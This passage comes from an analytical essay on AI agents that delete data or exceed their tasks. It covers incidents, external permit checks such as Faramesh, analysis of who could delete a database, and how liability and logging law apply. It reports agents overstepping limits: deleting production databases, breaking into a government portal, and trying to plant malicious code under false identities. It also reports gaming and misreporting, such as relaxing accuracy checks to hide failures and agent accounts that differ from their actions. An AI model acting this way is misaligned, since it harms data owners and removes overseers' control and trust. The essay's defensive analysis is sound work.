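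An off-site copy therefore turned what looked like a permanent loss into an outage. It helped rental firms less, since they had to reconstruct bookings by hand while their customers waited.

Other owners' backups have been less effective. Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that in July 2026 an agent running Claude Opus 5 destroyed a production database it had treated as a test database, and the backups saved only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped months of finished editing. Both are brief press accounts without an independent investigation.

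In all these cases the command took moments. Whether its effects were permanent depended on earlier decisions about where to keep copies, how often to make them and who could delete them. The people who made those decisions should have to explain them, just as a refinery's operators have to explain an untested shutdown valve.

### How often does this happen?

Nobody knows how often AI agents cause incidents, and the available counts are unreliable. The Vienna Agentic Incidents Database has recorded 30 incidents with autonomous AI agents since 2022, according to ITWeb. They include deleted files and databases, intrusions, financial transactions and interference with shutdown controls. ITWeb also reports that OpenAI disclosed 53 cases in which its agents uploaded users' images to outside platforms. Since one company disclosed more cases of a single kind of mistake than the database has incidents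 in total, either most incidents never reach the database or it groups many of them together.

The entries can also be wrong about whether a loss was permanent. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), whose text an AI system generated, records "permanent data loss", although Lemkin got his data back. A count of irreversible actions based on such summaries would include this one and miss every loss that a company kept quiet. The counts also leave out the total number of agent tasks, so they can't show how often incidents happen. Thirty incidents in a million tasks would be a rate a thousand times higher than 30 in a billion.

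Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, found that agents took unsanctioned actions in the real world in 10 of 122 cybersecurity test runs (about 8%). In the most serious cases, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented false identities to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. This rate does not apply to ordinary work. The institute said it had misconfigured some of the tasks, making them difficult or impossible to complete as intended. Agents might take such actions less often when their tasks are achievable, but people also give agents badly specified tasks outside laboratories.

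On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to research public healthcare spending broke into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics. The government has criticised OpenAI for taking almost three months to report it. OpenAI later shelved the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra because internal tests had found that the model had problems staying within the scope of a task and seeking authorisation. OpenAI's head of safety systems explained the decision to Live Science but gave no failure rate.

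### Can an agent answer for what it did?

After the July 2026 deletion, the agent's report read, in Antipov's Russian version, "The database is destroyed. I am to blame." The admission is candid, but no forum can do anything to the agent that would matter to it.

A computing specialist tempted to hide a problem knows they could lose a promotion, a job or access to the machines for doing so, whereas an agent has nothing comparable to lose. DeBardeleben, a researcher at Los Alamos National Laboratory, calls this mismatch "accountability asymmetry".

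Agents may already be able to predict consequences, but DeBardeleben argues that this is different from having to bear them. An agent might correctly predict that relaxing an accuracy check will conceal an error, and relax it anyway if its instructions reward finishing the job. Developers could try to give agents something to lose, such as an interest in staying in operation, but DeBardeleben thinks this could backfire by giving them a reason to conceal their mistakes or resist being shut down.

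A stronger objection is that nobody expects an autopilot to fear punishment either. The law holds the manufacturer and the airline responsible, so they take care. DeBardeleben accepts most of this but argues that liability can affect an agent's action only through controls the organisation puts in place beforehand. Otherwise it only determines who pays afterwards. That seems right, and it makes the argument more about preparation than about AI. For example, a company that gives an agent its passwords and relies on insurance has an incentive to be careful but hasn't yet acted on it.

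The argument also slightly overstates the reliability of human operators. Fear of dismissal doesn't prevent typing errors, and it sometimes leads people to hide them. Its main benefit is probably that it makes people hesitate. A new employee who found a powerful token while fixing a small fault would probably ask someone before using it to delete a storage volume. Since nothing comparable restrains an agent, DeBardeleben proposes that the process that suggests an action should never be the only one to approve and audit it.

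### A check outside the model

Writing down rules was not enough to make Crane's and Lemkin's agents follow them. An effective check has to be outside the model, where the model's output cannot change it, and the company has to decide which actions need one.

Here is how a car-rental company might sort an agent's actions. The categories are an illustration:

| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Treatment |
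|---|---|---|
| Read one day's bookings | Nothing changes, unless the agent sends them elsewhere | Allow and log |
| Change a web address | Yes, by changing it back | Allow with a token that can do nothing else |
| Delete a storage volume | Yes, if the host delays the deletion | Delay, and notify a named person |
| Email every customer | No | A person approves the exact text |
| Delete the backups | No | Refuse all requests from agents |

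Most of an agent's work falls into the first two rows. This matters because people who approve dozens of requests in a session stop reading them, so the company should request approval only for the few actions that need a decision.

Narrow credentials limit the damage an agent can do if other safeguards fail. If PocketOS's token had worked only for web addresses, the agent's command would have returned an error. Agents can also connect to Railway through an interface that lets the user choose which projects the agent can reach and uses tokens that soon expire.

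Delaying a destructive action leaves time to cancel it. Abdelwahab summarises Railway's approach as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". Railway now holds all deletions for 48 hours, however they are requested. It can also stage changes, collecting them in a list for someone to review before any take effect.

Companies should log the actions an agent was refused as well as those it completed. Some agents the AI Security Institute tested looked for ways around obstacles, so a refusal may be the earliest sign that an agent is about to depart from its task. Degioanni adds that the log must come from a source the agent can't modify, since the agent's own account may not match what it did.

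*Faramesh*, a proposal from January 2026, puts several of these ideas into one mechanism, which handles each action in four steps:

1. It converts the agent's request into a standard form, so that two requests that differ only in layout count as the same action, and computes a short fingerprint of it.
2. It compares the action with a written policy and the current state of the system, and then permits it, refuses it or defers it to a person.
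3. If the answer is yes, it signs a permit that carries the fingerprint and an expiry time. The tool acts only if it receives a permit that matches.
4. It records the decision in a log where each entry depends on the one before, so that a later alteration shows.

If the policy is missing or the check fails to run, the action does not go ahead. Identical requests under the same policy and conditions always get the same answer, so an investigator can replay a decision and see which rule produced it. An investigator can't do this with a language model that may answer the same request differently each time.

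Amjad Fatmi of Faramesh Labs, who wrote the paper, tested a prototype on one Apple workstation. The median decision took 2.24 milliseconds. None of 10,000 direct calls without a permit succeeded. When Fatmi sent a million copies of one request, the system never carried it out twice. In 200 trials with a timeout or an emergency stop, it refused or deferred the action every time.

Fatmi defines "coverage" as the share of attempts that did not lead to an action without a valid permit, and reports 99.93% in normal operation. Taken literally, this means about seven attempts in 10,000 did lead to such an action. Fatmi attributes the gap to faults and malformed requests deliberately introduced in the test, but doesn't reconcile this with the table in which no attempt succeeded.

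The benchmark shows that such a check can be fast enough not to slow agents down too much. It doesn't measure how many harmful or useful actions a realistic policy would block. *Faramesh* also doesn't address whether an action is wise, so its check would let an agent delete the wrong volume if the policy allowed deletions.

A more practical difficulty is that the tool itself has to check for a permit. The unauthorised calls in the benchmark failed because the tools required one. Railway's server required only a token, so even if PocketOS had installed Faramesh around its agent, the agent could still have called Railway directly with the token it had found.

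### Who could delete the database?

A company can find openings like that by identifying every group of people and programs able to cause a particular action. Wu and colleagues, who separated the five stages from proposal to change, offer a method for doing this based on who can act, regardless of who is supposed to.

Suppose a company keeps its customer database with a hosting firm, and its coding agent runs on a developer's laptop. Officially, deleting the database requires a request from the agent and approval from two managers, Priya and Tom. One IT administrator can reset both managers' logins. The laptop also contains an old token that the host accepts for any command.

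The analysis starts with a list of what each route to the deletion requires and who can supply it:

| Route | Condition | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Official procedure | Delete request | Agent |
| Official procedure | Priya's approval | Priya, or the administrator after resetting her login |
| Official procedure | Tom's approval | Tom, or the administrator after resetting his login |
| Old token | Direct command to the host | Agent |

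The host carries out any valid command automatically, so it adds no separate decision to either route.

Wu and colleagues treat accounts as one party if the same person controls them or can recover them. Both approvals therefore belong to the administrator, and since a set counts each member once, the official procedure requires:

{agent, administrator, administrator} = {agent, administrator}

The log would show two approvals, but one person could have given both. The other route requires only:

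{agent}

The last step is to discard any group that contains a smaller group able to do the same thing. That removes {agent, administrator}, because the agent can do it alone. As long as the token exists, the approval procedure does not protect against the agent.

| Arrangement | Smallest group that can delete the database |
|---|---|
| Old token still works | Agent |
| Token revoked, but the administrator can reset both logins | Agent and administrator |
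| Each manager has a security key that the administrator cannot replace | Agent, Priya and Tom |

If the administrator can also send the delete request, the second row needs to list only the administrator. The host's engineers could presumably delete the volume under every arrangement, so a complete table would list them separately for each one. Keeping a backup with another company wouldn't stop them, but it would make the loss recoverable.

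The agent appears in the table because it can cause the deletion. But it can't be accountable for the deletion, so the company should record which person is responsible for each of the agent's powers.

Wu and colleagues report a weakness in the protocol of their employer, Chengdu Havenlon Security Technology. The ordinary route to an action needs five independent parties, but someone who can replace a certificate reduces that to three. They also leave open whether the deployed product has a route that avoids its final check.

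The method's main weakness is that it depends on a complete list of powers. PocketOS believed its token could only change web addresses. If it had done this analysis in March 2026, it would have left the token out and concluded that the database was safer than it was. A company can reduce that risk by testing each credential's powers on a copy of its system instead of relying on memory.

### Harm in permitted steps

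Checks on individual actions can miss harm that comes from a combination of them. DeBardeleben describes an agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation. It could relax an accuracy threshold, add artificial damping to stabilize the simulation, or remove the measurement that revealed the problem. An engineer might have good reasons to allow each of these changes, but any of them could make the simulation finish while hiding that its result is worthless. Some harms of this kind appear only after many small decisions.

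Limits on the total effect of an agent's actions can help. If a policy forbids deleting the customer table but allows changes to single records, an agent could still blank 50,000 addresses one by one. A cap of 200 changes a day would stop it at 200 on the first day. But no cap would detect the ruined simulation, because it involved few changes and only someone who understands the physics would notice their effect. For work like this, a separate person or system has to check the result as well as the steps.

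The other objection is that reversibility is hard to label in advance. Sufi disagreed with about half of the draft ratings for software tools, and the same action can deserve different labels depending on how it is carried out, as with Railway's deletions before April 2026. Uploads, such as those of users' images in OpenAI's 53 cases, are easy to mislabel as reversible because the user can delete the file a minute later. Deleting it doesn't remove a copy that a stranger has saved.

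Making actions reversible is usually better than arguing about which ones to label reversible. Railway did this when it delayed every deletion, whatever the customer thought a token was for. A company could instead treat every action it is unsure about as irreversible. That would be safe, but people would get many more approval requests and read each one less carefully.

A delay helps only if someone notices the deletion in time. If an agent deletes an archive at six o'clock on a Friday evening, a 48-hour window closes at six on Sunday, before anyone returns to the office. The host should therefore alert a named person who can cancel the deletion from home, and wait longer if nobody replies.

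## Who is liable, and on what evidence?

When an AI agent deletes a database, the businesses that lose their data may want compensation. They can't get it from the agent, because it owns nothing and courts don't treat it as a legal person. They have to find a person or company that is liable under some legal rule, and then prove what that rule requires. Proving it is often harder, because the defendant usually holds the records of what the agent did.

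### Does a responsibility gap leave victims without a remedy?

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can fairly be held responsible for what a learning machine does. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that people are responsible only for what they control. A manufacturer's manual tells the operator how a machine will behave, which gives the operator control and therefore responsibility. But a machine that keeps learning may change in ways that neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict. In one of the paper's examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. Matthias concludes that nobody can justly hold the manufacturer responsible for that failure.

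*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies a similar argument to war. Suppose an autonomous weapon deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned the army about this risk, the commander didn't choose the target, and the machine can't suffer a punishment. Sparrow compares the machine to a child soldier, who can decide whom to shoot but is too young to be punished fairly. Since he thinks a just war requires someone who can answer for each death, he concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

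These arguments are much stronger about blame than about compensation. Matthias treats moral responsibility and liability together, but a court can make someone pay without showing that they controlled the event. An employer pays for a delivery driver's careless crash, and a manufacturer can owe damages for a defective kettle however carefully it ran the factory. Matthias himself mentions insurance and taxation as ways to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. Sparrow's argument has more force in criminal law, where a serious conviction normally requires personal fault, but it would not stop a state from compensating the soldiers' families.

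*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that the responsibility gap consists of four problems, which can arise even when the machine doesn't learn. The last column below is an assessment of how far liability can help with each.

| Gap | What goes wrong | What liability can do |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Nobody deserves blame, because nobody could foresee or prevent the harm | Compensate the victim anyway |
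| Moral accountability | A doctor can't explain a diagnosis that came from software | Little, unless a lawsuit brings out the reasons |
| Public accountability | Officials can't explain a decision because a contractor wrote the program | Little, especially if the case settles |
| Active responsibility | Engineers or managers don't think that preventing harm is their job | Give their employer a financial reason to change that |

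Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn against "legal solutionism", the belief that new legal rules alone can solve these problems. Robodebt supports the warning, because the government paid large settlements but no court ruled on whether officials had known that the scheme was unlawful.

Other philosophers think the gap either doesn't exist or isn't worrying. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, argues that technology doesn't create one, because practices of holding people responsible are flexible enough to cope with new machines. Peter Königs accepts that gaps may occur but doesn't find them worrying, since anyone who was careless, reckless or malicious is still to blame. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that a responsibility gap is a problem by definition, just as a calamity is.

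But Champagne's defence makes the gap very rare. It applies only to a robot with something like free will, and if the manufacturer had some input into a particular act, the robot was not truly autonomous. None of the systems in the earlier cases meets that standard. Engineers wrote the rule that made Cruise's car pull over, and Knight Capital's staff reused the flag that started Power Peg. Königs's view fits these cases better, because in each someone could have prevented the harm months earlier without predicting exactly what the machine would do.

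### Why is paying for the harm not enough?

A liability rule can hold the right company responsible and still give it too little incentive to be careful. The economist Steven Shavell explained why in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) and *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A firm can't pay more than it owns, so it has no financial reason to prevent harm beyond that amount. It may also pay nothing if the victims don't know who hurt them, can't prove it, or find out only after the firm has closed.

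Suppose a firm with €10 million in assets runs a system that could cause €100 million in harm. A precaution costing €0.5 million would reduce the probability of that harm by one percentage point. For society, the precaution is worth:

0.01 × 100 million = €1 million

That is twice its cost. But the firm can lose only €10 million, so for the firm it is worth:

0.01 × 10 million = €0.1 million

The firm saves €0.4 million by leaving out the precaution. If it had to pay for all harm regardless of fault, it would need at least €50 million in assets for the precaution to pay for itself.

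Shavell showed that a negligence rule, under which a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, can do better. Under that rule, a careful firm owes nothing, so the precaution removes its entire expected bill instead of one percentage point of it. Suppose the precaution reduces the probability from 6% to 5%. Without it, the firm expects to pay 0.06 × 10 million = €0.6 million, which is more than the precaution costs. The table also shows what happens if the victims of a careless firm can prove their case only half the time:

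| Rule | Precaution's value to the firm if the risk falls from 2% to 1% | If the risk falls from 6% to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Pay regardless of fault | €0.1 million | €0.1 million |
| Pay if negligent, and victims can always prove it | €0.2 million | €0.6 million |
| Pay if negligent, and victims can prove it half the time | €0.1 million | €0.3 million |

The firm buys the precaution in only one of the six cases, and even then it would not if the evidence were weak. A firm that keeps poor records may therefore have less reason to be careful, as well as a better chance of winning in court.

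This argument for requiring permission before the act doesn't depend on Liu's claim that entitlement matters more than the quality of the decision. A regulator can refuse to let the firm operate until it has taken the precaution, regardless of the firm's assets. The argument also applies to rich firms if courts undervalue the loss. In the earlier housing example, the association expected to pay 100 for an eviction that cost the tenant 1,500, so it would take too little care however much money it had.

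Requiring permission has drawbacks, as Shavell recognised. A firm usually knows more than a regulator about its risks and the cost of precautions, and a permit system is expensive to run even when nothing goes wrong, whereas courts become involved only after an accident. Requiring permission therefore makes most sense for harm that the firm could not pay for or that money would not repair. Liability alone is probably enough for a €300 mistake by a shopping agent.

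### California rules out one excuse

Since January 2026, section 1714.46 of California's civil code has barred defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*, 2026).

The Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of the bill for state senators, reports no known case of a defendant winning with that argument. Its example of a failed attempt is from Canada, where in 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-price ticket to travel to his grandmother's funeral and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount and told a tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02.

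The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade association TechNet worried that the bill might stop companies from presenting any evidence about an AI system. Senators amended it in September 2025 to clarify that defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability and point to other people's fault. The law therefore rules out an excuse that courts would probably have rejected anyway, and the claimant must still prove the rest of the case.

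Allowing arguments about foreseeability may also partly restore the excuse that an agent acted by itself, because a company can still argue that no reasonable developer would have expected what its agent did. Whether the harm was foreseeable depends on how precisely the court describes it. Few people would have predicted that a coding agent would find a token meant for managing web addresses and use it to delete a storage volume, but many would have predicted that an agent with powerful credentials might misuse them. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) discusses the proposal that courts should use the more general description. Yao thinks this helps establish that someone had a duty to take care, but doesn't help divide the fault between the user and the developer.

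### What does a claimant have to prove in the EU?

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including software used over the internet, as a product, and claimants don't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Older rules still govern earlier products, but a substantial update can bring a product under the new directive.

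The claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. The directive makes this easier in several ways:

- If the claimant has enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence that it holds. If the company fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
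- If technical complexity still makes the proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely.

The company can try to rebut each presumption. It can also escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, unless national law removes that defence. This defence is the closest the directive comes to Matthias's gap, because an unforeseeable fault in a learning system might qualify. But a company that still controls its software after the sale can't escape liability by showing that a later update introduced the defect.

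Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damaged property, or lost data that they didn't use for work. The tenant whose flat the software wrongly marked as empty could try to claim for the furniture and photographs, but the lost tenancy itself doesn't count as damage. PocketOS couldn't claim for its deleted database, because it is a company and used the data for business.

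The directive is also aimed mainly at manufacturers and importers. To claim against the housing association, which only used the software, the tenant would have to rely on national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help with such claims. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

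The AI Act should make evidence easier to find, though it doesn't create a right to compensation. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically. Both the provider and the organisation using the system must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Providers must report serious incidents, normally within 15 days, but within 10 if someone has died and within two if critical infrastructure is disrupted. When a decision involves certain high-risk systems, the person affected can also ask the organisation that used them to explain their role.

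The logging rules start on the same postponed dates as the human oversight rules, the earlier of which is 2 December 2027. The duty to report incidents depends on the same classification, so it will have little practical effect before then. For almost a year, and longer for AI in regulated products, people can therefore sue over new software under the Product Liability Directive even though the AI Act does not yet require its maker to log anything.

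Six months is also a short time to keep evidence. A claimant generally has three years to bring a product liability claim, from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible. If someone discovers after eight months that they lost a job because of a false record, the provider may already have lawfully deleted the log.

### Negligence, strict liability or agency?

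American courts can apply several older doctrines to AI agents, but there are few final rulings on how to do so. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, published in August 2026, the law professor Ryan Calo says courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if they see AI as socially useful. Strict liability would make a company pay for harm even if it had not been careless. Without it, claimants would have to show that a company was negligent in how it tested, released, monitored or safeguarded its system, which is hard while the industry is still working out what reasonable care requires.

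A court can sometimes infer carelessness from the event itself. Anat Lior, another law professor, gives Axios the example of a driverless car running a red light, where nobody needs its internal data to see that something went wrong. This inference works less well for an agent with many possible users and routes. Axios also describes an Australian who asked an agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. The result was plainly wrong, but a court couldn't tell from it whether the user's request, the developer's safeguards or the gym's security was to blame.

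Strict product liability may reach further than Calo's prediction suggests. In *Garcia v Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot's maker after her 14-year-old son, who had had long exchanges with the chatbot, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed her product liability claims to proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app's design, not the ideas it expressed. The judge didn't decide whether the app was defective, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

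Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, proposes treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which would make product liability claims easier. In many US states, a manufacturer is liable for a bottle that leaves the factory cracked, no matter how careful it was, while someone who challenges the bottle's design must show that a safer design was reasonable. Defining adequate training data is much harder than comparing a cracked bottle with the intended one, so the parties might still end up arguing over design.

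Herbosch also thinks causation is less of an obstacle than many lawyers assume, because medical cases raise similar problems. A patient might have died even with the right treatment. Some courts compensate for the lost chance. If a doctor's mistake reduced the chance of survival from 40% to 10%, the family can recover 30% of the damages. A court could use the same reasoning if a proper check would have stopped an agent only some of the time. But it would need evidence of how often the check works, such as results from tests that plant false cases in an officer's queue.

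Agency law covers people who act for others, including when an employer must pay for an employee's mistakes and when a representative's promise binds a client. It doesn't fit software neatly, because an agent in this legal sense must be a person or an organisation. In *Mobley v Workday*, for example, the potential agent was the company whose software screened job applicants, not the software itself. A federal judge in California ruled in July 2024 that the company could be the employers' agent under discrimination law.

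Yao, a researcher at Stanford, uses agency law and related doctrines as analogies. One case in Yao's paper comes from a *New York Times* report. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. He said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

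The proposed rules depend on how much the person controlled:

- If a person directs each step, as with a search engine, ordinary product law applies.
- If the person sets a goal and the agent chooses how to reach it, the closest comparison is hiring an independent contractor. The court looks at who controlled the method. Heyneman asked for access to Davos, but the agent chose the sponsorship and never asked him to approve it.
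- If the agent leaves its task altogether, Yao compares it with an employee who abandons a delivery round to run a personal errand, for which the employer normally doesn't pay. Responsibility then shifts towards the developer through strict product liability.

Comparing an agent to an employee on a personal errand is risky for victims, because the employee can still owe compensation and the agent can't. If a court excuses the user because the agent left its task, and then finds no defect in the product, nobody pays the victim. A court should therefore be slower to excuse the user of an agent than the employer of a driver, particularly if the user gave the agent a vague goal and access to a bank account.

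Developers can also influence an agent after the customer has started using it. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a shopping agent with hidden instructions to favour shops that share revenue with its developer. It also summarises work by Christina Lee, who calls such developers "shadow principals". She argues that agency law gives courts no clear basis for imposing certain duties on them, and proposes adapting the duty of loyalty to cover them. The shopping agent's customer would learn of the hidden instructions only if somebody had to disclose them.

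### Three companies and one mistake

Dividing responsibility becomes harder when one company's agent passes work to another's. Suppose a customer asks company X's travel-booking agent for a hotel room in June. X's agent asks company Y's agent to find a room, and Y's agent uses company Z's agent to pay. The customer ends up with a non-refundable booking for July. One of the three agents must have changed the month, but nobody recorded the messages between them.

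In an ordinary civil case, the claimant has to show that a particular defendant more likely than not caused the loss. If the evidence points equally to X, Y and Z, the probability for each is one in three, so the customer loses against all of them. American courts sometimes make an exception. In *Summers v Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards the same man, and one of them hit him in the eye. The California Supreme Court made each hunter prove that he hadn't fired the shot that hit the man. But both hunters had been careless, while two of the three software companies may have done nothing wrong.

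In a 2026 blog post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, Srinivasan points out that California's new law doesn't solve this problem, because it doesn't specify which of several companies should pay. She proposes that regulators require a record of every hand-off, showing which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who built it. She also suggests a presumption that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless it can show otherwise. That would put the burden on company X, which is better placed than the customer to choose partners that keep records.

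### Will insurance cover it?

Insurance can make up for a firm's lack of assets. If the firm in Shavell's example had to buy cover for the full €100 million, taking the precaution would cut a fair premium by €1 million, which is more than the €0.5 million the precaution costs. This works only if the insurer can check that the firm has taken the precaution. Otherwise the premium is the same either way, and the firm saves money by skipping it.

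Insurers are also wary of AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for many American insurers, introduced optional clauses that insurers can add to general business policies to exclude harm from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a wider exclusion for some policies that protect directors and professionals. A business might discover only after an accident that its policy contains such an exclusion. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling specialist policies, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, that cover some claims over AI tools performing below an agreed level.

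Insurers have a good commercial reason for caution. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of a €1 million loss in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about €10 million and will rarely pay more than €20 million. If every business uses the same model and one fault would affect them all, the expected payout is still €10 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance of having to pay €1 billion at once. Waymo's remote workers faced the same kind of problem when one power cut triggered help requests from hundreds of cars.

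An insurance exclusion makes the business pay for its own mistakes, which might encourage more care, but it can pay only up to what it owns. Once that money runs out, anyone else it has harmed gets nothing. For actions that could cause lasting harm, a regulator could require proof of insurance before granting permission. If no insurer will sell cover at a price the business can afford, the regulator should at least find out why before the system runs.

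### What does an adequate record contain?

Most of these rules depend on knowing what happened. A log of the final command is not enough, since it would show that PocketOS's database received a valid instruction to delete a volume but not why the agent sent it or whether anyone had meant to allow it. For the housing association, an adequate record would look something like this (the entries are invented):

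| What the record must show | Entry | What it helps to prove |
|---|---|---|
| What the system proposed | End the tenancy of flat 12, based on a rent record under the tenant's name | Whether the software confused two people |
| Who or what permitted it | Automatic rule 7, approved by the housing director in March | Who had authorised such evictions |
| Which conditions it checked | Name matched; no visit; no phone call | Whether anyone took reasonable care |
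| What happened | Tenancy closed at 9.02; clearance ordered at 9.03 and carried out two days later | What caused the loss, and how long anyone had to stop it |
| Who held the log | The software company, with a copy at an outside archive | Whether someone with a stake in the case could have changed it |

The first four entries follow Wu and colleagues' stages from proposal to change. The log also needs the versions of the software and the rule, because either may change before a trial. For an agent, it should include the user's exact instructions and every later correction. Yao treats this history as the main evidence of where an agent departed from what the user authorised. According to The Regulatory Review, a bill that US senator Mark Warner introduced in 2026 would require consumer agents to keep records of their actions and to work under documented, limited and revocable permission.

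If an officer approved the eviction, the log should record the approval, what the officer saw and how long they had to decide. If it records only who pressed the button, the company could use the officer as a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

Custody of the log matters because whoever keeps it may be the one who is liable. In the Benavides case, the plaintiffs' expert recovered crash data that Tesla said it couldn't find. A copy held by someone else makes such disputes less likely, and chaining the entries together, as *Faramesh* does, makes later changes visible. Neither measure helps if the system never recorded an important event. Vehicle recorders that store speed and braking would not have shown why Cruise's car pulled over.

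Detailed logs can contain private information about tenants or customers, and they are expensive to search. They also can't fully explain why a language model chose one action over another, but a court usually doesn't need that explanation. It can decide that the association was careless because nobody visited the flat, without knowing how the software weighed the two names. The same log would help a careful company by proving that an officer did visit.

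### What happens when the record is missing?

A missing record helps different parties under different rules:

| Rule | If there is a good record | If there isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The claimant can point to the check that somebody left out | The claimant usually loses, unless the accident itself suggests carelessness |
| Strict product liability in the US | Carelessness doesn't matter, and the record shows whether a defect caused the loss | The maker can blame the user's instructions, and the claimant may be unable to disprove it |
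| EU Product Liability Directive | The company can use it to rebut a presumed defect | The court presumes a defect if the company withholds evidence it has; otherwise the claimant may still have to show that a defect is likely |
| Agency law | The instructions show whether the agent stayed within its task | The user and the developer can each blame the other |
| California's section 1714.46 | A defendant can show that someone else was at fault | The defendant can't blame the AI's autonomy, but the claimant still has to prove the case |
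| Permission before the act | The regulator can check whether the operator followed its conditions | The regulator can refuse or withdraw permission before anyone suffers harm |

Even a perfect record won't help someone whose defendant has immunity, as ERCOT did after the Texas blackouts.

Courts treat a company that destroys evidence more harshly than one that never created it. In US federal courts, a party that expects a lawsuit has to preserve relevant electronic records. If it fails to and the records can't be replaced, the judge can tell the jury to presume that they were unfavourable to that party, but only after finding that it meant to deprive the other side of them. Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve documents about an incident at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Such a request can only preserve logs that already exist.

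The EU directive has a similar weakness. A court can order a company to disclose only evidence that it has, so the presumption that applies when a company fails to disclose evidence may not apply to one that recorded nothing. The claimant would instead have to show that a defect is likely but excessively difficult to prove. The directive therefore gives a company with something to hide a reason to keep fewer records, at least until the AI Act's logging duties begin.

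Legislators could remove that advantage with a narrow presumption. If a system can take irreversible actions and its log has no record of a required check, a court should presume that the check didn't take place. The company could rebut this with other evidence, such as an officer's diary or a phone bill. The presumption would add little work for a careful company, because recording that a check has passed takes much less effort than carrying it out.

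It should apply to whoever controlled the log, which may not be the organisation the victim knows about. If the software company deletes the record of an eviction, the housing association may be unable to defend itself through no fault of its own. The association can avoid much of that risk by insisting before it signs the contract that it receive its own copy of every entry.
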